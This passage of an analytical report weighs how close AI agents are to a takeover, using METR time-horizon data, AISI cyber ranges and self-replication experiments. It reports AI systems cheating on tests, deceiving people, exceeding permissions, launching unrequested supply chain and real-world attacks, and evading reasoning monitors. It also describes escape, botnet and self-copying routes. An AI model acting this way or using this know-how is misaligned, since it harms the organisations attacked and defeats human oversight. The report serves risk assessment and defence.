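The 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached roughly 16 hours (the newsletter Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*), but its 80% horizon was 4 hours (technology writer Ramez Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

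When METR added Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models were solving some of the hardest ones it had. Lee points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

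The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that no human tester had completed. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of about four months, that shift equals only about five months of progress.

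Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies, so its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

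METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

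An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and an agent can also run for days without achieving anything. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. METR has in mind tasks more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A group of agents could divide the separable parts of a takeover plan among themselves, but the remaining parts would still be long tasks in METR's sense.

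### Judgement and real work

Agents do best when they can easily check whether they are making progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, states that agents completed software projects with this feature that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth, or anticipating what an adversary would do, all of which a takeover plan would need.

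The November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks lack an automatic check that tells the agent whether its answer is right, as would most decisions in a long plan against human opponents, though neither task otherwise looks much like a conspiracy.

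Agents also have much shorter horizons on real work inside AI companies. Naam estimated from the companies' published data that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. He calculated that the 80% horizon predicted from benchmark scores is 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

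Part of this gap exists because METR's human testers start a task with little background, like a new employee. Someone who already knew the project might be up to ten times faster, so a 16-hour METR task might take them only a couple of hours. This explains a factor of ten at most, and much of the rest is probably due to the messiness of real work.

OpenAI's agents are improving at real work too. According to a Russian technology news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI says that agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of 4–8 hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor model training but only 25% of those to write code for running models. OpenAI cautions that the trend may partly reflect changes in which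 tasks staff gave to agents as the models improved.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The figures from real work are probably the better guide to a takeover plan as a whole, since such a plan would be unfamiliar and involve many decisions that no test can score. Some parts, such as breaking into a computer, would be closer to the benchmarks because the agent usually knows at once whether it has succeeded. Researchers measure separate time horizons for such tasks.

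### How failures add up

Even an agent that is very reliable at single steps can be bad at long plans. If a plan has 50 necessary steps, the steps are independent, and the agent has a 95% chance of completing each one, the whole plan succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95^50).

The plan is much more likely to succeed if the agent can retry each failed step once. A step then stops the plan only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so the plan succeeds about 88% of the time (0.9975^50). Without retries, the agent would need to get each step right 99.75% of the time to do as well. Noticing a mistake and trying again can therefore help more than a large improvement in skill.

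A programmer can usually retry after a failed test, having lost only time, but a burglar who sets off an alarm usually can't. If every failed step leads to detection, and detection ends the plan, the agent can't retry and its chance of success falls back to 8%.

In practice, some failures would attract attention and others would not. Let d be the share of failed attempts that lead to detection and end the plan. With one retry, the chance of getting through a step is 0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − d) × 0.95. The results for 50 steps are:

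| Failed attempts that end the plan (d) | Success with one retry per step | Success with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% | 77% |
| 50% | 26% | 27% |
| 100% | 8% | 8% |

When half of all failures end the plan, unlimited retries are hardly better than a single retry. The agent can improve its chances only by failing less often or by choosing steps where failure is harmless.

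These numbers depend on people responding when they detect something, but OpenAI let the agents' run continue after the alert of 27 June. Although the agents made many mistakes after that, d was low because few of those mistakes had consequences. Defenders can raise d considerably by acting on the alarms they already have, even if the agents remain just as capable.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to extend METR's measurements to longer plans. For an agent that succeeds at 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 4-hour tasks, METR's curve gives a 9% success rate on a 160-hour task, which is about a month of full-time work. If the agent were instead equally likely to fail in every hour of work, as in the example with 50 equal steps, its chance of success would halve every 16 hours, and it would complete the month-long task only 0.1% of the time.

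The two curves are close together for short tasks (80% and 84% at 4 hours), so it is hard to tell from tests on short tasks which curve is more accurate. That depends on whether agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a job. People usually become less likely to fail because they learn the job while doing it.

If horizons kept doubling every four months, the 50% horizon would reach 160 hours around the middle of 2027, and the 80% horizon would do so in early 2028. The second date is more relevant to a plan that allows only one attempt. But both dates are for benchmark tasks, and Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict.

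### METR's Frontier Risk Report

To last, an operation by unauthorised agents would have to stay undetected or survive being detected. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether agents inside AI companies could do either. The report concerns rogue deployments, which METR defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

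Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR assessed each company as a whole, whereas most evaluations cover a single model around the time of its release. The broader assessment suits the question because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, often with more access to important systems than any customer would give it.

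METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether the attempts could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Means and motive correspond roughly to capability and propensity.

On means, METR found that agents were strong at engineering but weak at strategy and stealth, as described above. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The most capable models also needed to reason in ordinary language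 to solve hard problems, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. A highly robust deployment is one that could stay hidden at a significant scale while the company was actively investigating, or keep running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

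The companies had considerable influence over what METR could publish. They could redact non-public information, and any of them could have quietly withdrawn before approving the release of its information. METR acknowledges sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and says its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected its decisions. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. An outside assessor would have known far less about the internal models without the companies' cooperation.

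The July incident, two months later, fits the first half of METR's conclusion. It is debatable whether this was a rogue deployment, since OpenAI itself had started the agents' runs, but the agents worked for days on projects that nobody at the company had approved. The incident did not properly test the second half, because OpenAI replaced the package store to repair a service and was not yet looking for a group. The attack faded after several of its main coordinators stopped running, which suggests that the group had done little to prepare for losing them.

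METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, but no repeat seems to have appeared by the end of November. Its report of 5 November covers only how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. METR's finding that agents could not make rogue deployments highly robust is therefore still based on models from early 2026, several generations behind those companies were using by November.

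## Breaking into computer systems

To keep running despite their developers' attempts to stop them, agents would need machines that the developers could not switch off. They could get these by breaking into other people's computers. Break-ins could also give them passwords that may open further systems without more hacking, payment accounts that could bring in money, and private messages that could reveal what the defenders know. Agents that controlled a power company's computers could cause harm well beyond those computers.

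These gains depend on tasks of very different difficulty. The easiest is breaking into one weak system, since an attacker can try many systems until one turns out to be unprotected. Crossing a defended network is harder, because the attacker has to get past several access controls between the entry point and the target. Holding many systems is harder still when defenders are changing credentials and searching each machine for intruders. A takeover would probably require something like this last task, but most tests measure one of the first two.

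### Tests on undefended networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In each of its simpler tests, an agent must find a weakness in one self-contained system and use it to retrieve a piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level versions of these tests before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

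AISI also uses tasks of this kind to estimate time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold per year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

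The evidence on long tasks is limited, since only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what they can do. Still, the finding of rapid growth does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

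To test whether agents can combine such skills, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. The Decoder reports that one, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

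In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement might be luck, because a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range that involves industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to complete it.

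AISI notes that both ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and that agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. This made the ranges easier than most real targets in one important respect. In the earlier arithmetic for plans with many steps, it sets d, the share of failed attempts that end the plan, to zero. An agent that finishes 60% of the time under these conditions could do much worse if somebody responded to its mistakes.

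### A harder range

AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, had stronger security. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range imitates the computer network of an invented business whose research would be valuable to competitors. The network has separate sections for office work, administration and research, and its software automatically blocks some attacks. AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find in the earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one. The agents received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section.

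AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two such models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, had solved it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took about 43 hours and cost $429. The Zero Energy run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an unrelated fault cut short.

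| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
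| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Luck is unlikely to explain twelve successes out of twelve, but the agents had some help. A configuration error let them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start, though they still had no login details. AISI had also switched off one of the network's standard protections, because it did not work well in the simulation, and had removed the models' safeguards against hacking. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most company networks today, did not use cloud services. Above all, Zero Energy had no security team, so nobody investigated alarms or shut the agents out.

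AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed, since better supporting software or a bigger budget might improve the results. The NCSC judges it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. But its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the result also doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

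In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. Roughly, this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

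An outside test by the security company Irregular was a little less alarming. Irregular concluded that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not that it could successfully attack fully hardened ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 85% to 100% on tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on tasks that involved evading detection. If that pattern holds, models are getting better at breaking in faster than they are getting better at staying hidden, which would matter a great deal for a plan that has to go undetected for months.

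### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI told the agents to attack in the range tests, so those results show capability. AISI also tested whether models would attack systems outside their assignment, and published the results for Astra in September 2026. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it a simulated security exercise with no real targets and with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Astra completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

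Unclear instructions could explain this, so AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack. It often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI says the main limitation is that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation, but it thinks Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside one.

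Astra looks better in OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI placed a tempting shortcut in the infrastructure surrounding some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test involved in the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. Astra also considered unsanctioned coordination less often. In similar tasks, Sol speculated about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of a sample of its runs, compared with under 4% of Astra's.

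Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI designed the shortcut test after the July incident, and its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, so Astra may have learned restraint in situations like that incident but not in all others. OpenAI cautions that the absence of attacks in this test does not mean Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. Astra did cross boundaries in AISI's exercise. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use, but it is good evidence that a developer's own tests can miss a serious tendency.

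OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without OpenAI's internal monitors detecting them. METR found in early 2026 that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work, but OpenAI's results suggest this may not hold for newer models.

### Agents that reached real organisations

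Besides the July attack on Hugging Face, several agents under test attacked real organisations in 2026. In some cases the agents got past barriers meant to contain them, while in others the testers had left them able to reach outside systems. Only the first kind of case shows an ability to escape, so counting both kinds together would exaggerate how good agents are at it.

Four incidents at Anthropic were of the open-door kind. All occurred during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The agents were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and later found a fourth, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

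The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

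Anthropic at first described these incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. To test this with Mythos 5, researchers restarted the run from various points and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been partly luck, since it continued in most reruns.

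Each incident involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with others, hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about takeover plans, but they show that agents can compromise real organisations over many hours without help. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to investigate all four incidents independently for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

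AISI had a similar problem in its own tests, but for a different reason. Some agents attacked targets on the real internet while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so this was neither an escape nor a configuration error. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising, given that AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Most of the reported incidents involved Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

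In the Hugging Face attack, the OpenAI agents found their own way out of an environment meant to isolate them. It is debatable how impressive this was. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Hürriyet Daily News that the isolation was "extremely lax" and that no security engineer would have allowed the system to run. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files.

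### Amodei's warning about a botnet

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a group of agents like the one in July could become far more dangerous. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such agents might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it with a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers, according to NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be "extreme" by the measure of Shevlane and colleagues, but it would still be disruption rather than control of a society.

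His warning concerns what a swarm could do by some point between March and September 2027, not what one will do. Even that assumes that the agents' abilities keep improving quickly and work on a huge variety of systems. The agents would also need enough computing power, somewhere to run that people could not cut off, and a way to keep control of the hijacked computers while companies and governments tried to remove them.

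The evidence for rapid improvement is strong. If cyber time horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in 6 months and 5.9 in 12. AISI's announcement about Zero Energy came less than three months after Amodei's warning and surprised the people who had built the test. Access could also spread quickly, and nobody could withdraw an open-weight model once people had downloaded it. The NCSC cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the best ones by four to six months, and concludes that some will probably match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027.

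Agents might also cause enormous damage without attacking most of the internet directly. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel says agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Damage spread this way by accident in 2024, when a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

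Many security researchers nevertheless think a takeover of the whole internet is very unlikely. Misra argues in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet has no central switch or single operating system to compromise, because it consists of many networks with equipment from different manufacturers. Greg Notch of the security company Expel objects that Amodei skipped the steps between the idea of a takeover and an actual one. Amodei appears to have extrapolated from the July incident, in which the agents were taking a hacking test with their safeguards off.

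Computing power may be a bigger obstacle. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because the hijacked devices do simple work, but AI agents need powerful chips. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told Sabin that this need gives defenders a "leash" they never had on a botnet. Companies that sell access to models can monitor the agents and cut them off, and anyone running an open-weight model still has to pay for the machines. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says very few places have enough computing power to host the best models.

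This argument is strongest if every hijacked computer has to run its own copy of the model. It is weaker if a smaller number of agents in a few data centres could manage a large, ordinary botnet. Defenders would then have fewer machines running agents to find, but they would still have to find them, and the hijacked computers might remain infected afterwards.

Amodei's claim is hard to defend if he literally means "the entire internet". A weaker claim, that agents could hold many poorly defended systems long enough to do great damage, seems much more plausible. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, similarly told CBS News that an attack need not reach the whole internet to be a disaster. But even the weaker claim depends on agents keeping control of systems while people try to remove them, and none of the AISI tests measures whether they could.

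No such botnet has been confirmed. Some people suspected AI when outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations in November 2026. Investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Two UK pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI had models look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems. Defenders have an advantage because they can give a model full access to their own code, while attackers often have to work from outside.

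However, finding a weakness helps defenders only if somebody repairs it. The NCSC now recommends repairs within hours, but schools, hospitals and water companies can take years to patch software and build defences. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the agency also expects well-resourced organisations to benefit most from AI-assisted defence, while those with old equipment and little money fall behind. AI-assisted patching may therefore protect banks and cloud companies but leave plenty of weaker machines for a botnet. Agents could use the botnet to cause disruption, but few of its machines could run a frontier model.

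## Copying themselves onto new machines

Agents that hijack other people's computers are still easy to stop if they run on their developer's servers. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, faded after several of its main coordinators stopped running. If they had first set up working copies of themselves on outside machines, the attack could have continued without them, and stopping it would have required finding and shutting down each copy.

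An agent replicates autonomously when it obtains computing resources and sets up working copies of itself, or of another model, without human help. In 2023, METR introduced the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to acquire resources, create copies, and adapt to new challenges in the outside world. Adaptation matters because a copy that cannot handle a changed password or a full disk would soon stop working. OpenAI and Anthropic used to treat replication as an ability that required safeguards, but both have since given it less weight.

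AISI divides replication into four parts in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in 2025:

- obtaining resources, above all machines to run on;
- exfiltrating weights, meaning getting the model's file out of the place where its developer keeps it;
- replicating onto those machines, so that the model and its agent software actually work there;
- persisting on the machines for a long time.

An agent that managed all four would have a foothold outside human control, but one that managed only the first three would gain almost nothing if a technician deleted its copy the next morning.

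### Three kinds of copy

An agent might copy its own weights. This is fairly simple for an agent that runs on an open-weight model, since anyone can download them. An agent that runs on a company's private model would first have to get the weights out of the company. The essay *Personality self-replicators* notes that this is hard for current models, partly because the files are very large and some companies have added safeguards against it.

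An agent could avoid that problem by installing a different, open-weight model. But the new model would usually be weaker than the original and might have different goals. The original agent could leave instructions and notes, but the new model might misunderstand them or refuse to follow them.

An agent could also run more copies of itself through somebody else's paid access to a model. Each copy would consist of the agent's software and files, and would send its requests to a leading company's servers. *Personality self-replicators* is mainly about agents of this kind. They need no special hardware, and the copies are as capable as the original, but they depend on a paid account that the company can close. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that the original and the copy both stop if the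 company turns off the server.

### From separate skills to a working copy

RepliBench contains 86 tasks in 20 families, each covering a small part of replication. AISI found that leading models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to set up copies on the machines and keep their access. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

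*RepliBench: Evaluating the Autonomous Replication Capabilities of Language Model Agents* (Black et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. A task counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model with only a 7% chance on each attempt would score about 52% (1 − 0.93^10). Outside a test, an agent might not get ten attempts, because a failed one could alert the machine's owner.

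AISI measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues. These figures are hard to translate into a chance of escape because, as AISI cautions, a model could pass every separate task and still fail to replicate from start to finish.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai put 32 models into the same agent software and asked each one to replicate itself, without telling it how. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original, had the same functions and responded to requests. Each model had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 managed to replicate themselves.

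The smallest model that copied itself had 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, and could run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. Only models that scored above a certain level on a general benchmark copied themselves, which suggests that this skill comes with general ability and needs no special training.

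Pan and colleagues defined the task as copying onto a device that the system could already access, so the agents did not have to break into anything. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of an earlier Fudan study, describes that study's task as rather trivial. The task took about 30 steps, mostly writing code and typing commands, which models were known to do well. The paper also criticizes the small number of trials. This is less of a problem for the later study, which included hundreds of attempts. But the paper accepts that the agents did copy themselves, and that OpenAI's own tests had not shown this.

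### Breaking in and then copying

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published the first experiment it knew of in which agents broke into a machine and replicated onto it. Air and colleagues gave each agent the address of a server and told it to break in and install a copy of a model there. They did not tell it how the server was vulnerable. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

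The results below are for the first server and leave out runs in which the agent refused the task. The number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Runs that took full control of the server | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
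| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

All three Claude models broke in almost every time, so better hacking does not explain the rise from 6% to 81% in under a year. The newest model was much better at the steps after the break-in, which are closer to ordinary technical work, such as moving a huge file, installing software and finding out why it won't start. OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time.

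None of the Claude or GPT models copied itself, because their weights stayed on their companies' servers. Claude Opus 4.6 instead installed a different, weaker model 81% of the time. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, but at most 33% of the time.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring capability, but they were common. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and with those counted, it produced a working copy in 15% of runs. Refusals could also interrupt a chain of copies. In one experiment, no copies of Qwen3.5-122B refused to attack the next machine in the second stage, but they refused in 327 of 421 runs in the third. A copied model therefore won't necessarily continue the project. Still, refusals are not a dependable safeguard, because they varied with the wording of the instructions and a model's owner can train them away.

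Air and colleagues tested whether each copy of a model could make another. When they allowed for refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, a copy there attacked a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland attacked one in India. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers ended the experiment. Palisade says that shutting down an agent spread over several countries would raise severe jurisdictional problems, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

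At about 50 minutes per copy, a single agent would become more than 16,000 in under 12 hours if every copy kept making another (2^14 = 16,384). This is an upper limit because it assumes that no attempt fails, nobody removes a copy, and there is always another vulnerable machine with the right hardware. In the experiment, the researchers had prepared every target and told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues did not test finding suitable machines at scale, but they think it would probably be the main bottleneck in the real world.

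The researchers also made the break-ins easy. Each server had one planted flaw of a common type and no defensive software, and its web application contained login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. An agent attacking a real company would usually have to take several more steps before it could install anything. But AISI's results on Zero Energy suggest that the newest models could complete many of those steps, at least when nobody is responding to the attack, so the planted flaws are probably a smaller weakness of the study than they were in May.

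### A worm that borrows computing power

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without human help. WannaCry, a worm that disrupted critical infrastructure across 150 countries in 2017, relied on a single flaw, and repairing that flaw was enough to stop it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype worm directed by an AI model. It works out a separate way into each machine, so no single repair would stop it.

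The Toronto study used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of chip that most AI models need. The worm installed the model on machines with a suitable GPU. Laptops, cameras and other weak devices ran only light software that sent queries to those machines. A population of agents could therefore spread to many computers that cannot run a model.

Guan and colleagues released the worm in an isolated virtual network of Linux, Windows and household devices. It reached half the network in about five days, much slower than ordinary worms, because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. It used common mistakes such as reused passwords and known weaknesses that nobody had repaired, including some published only hours earlier, but it did not discover any new flaws.

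The network was a worst case for defenders because it was not divided into sections. Guan and colleagues write that even basic divisions would have limited the worm substantially. But they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so a criminal version might be harder to detect. They have also kept the model's name and parts of the design secret, which was responsible but makes the result harder for other researchers to check.

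The study is better evidence about human attackers than about rogue agents. People designed the software that managed the worm's memory and reasoning, and an agent trying to spread the same way would have to build something similar or find a copy. Coding agents are good at building software, so this may not be much of an obstacle for the strongest models, but it would be harder for the small ones that fit on a single chip.

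### Small models on cheap devices

Anthropic took the idea further by asking whether agents could spread without expensive chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported tests on hardware that included off-brand Android TV boxes. These devices are often poorly secured, and owners rarely check what their devices are running.

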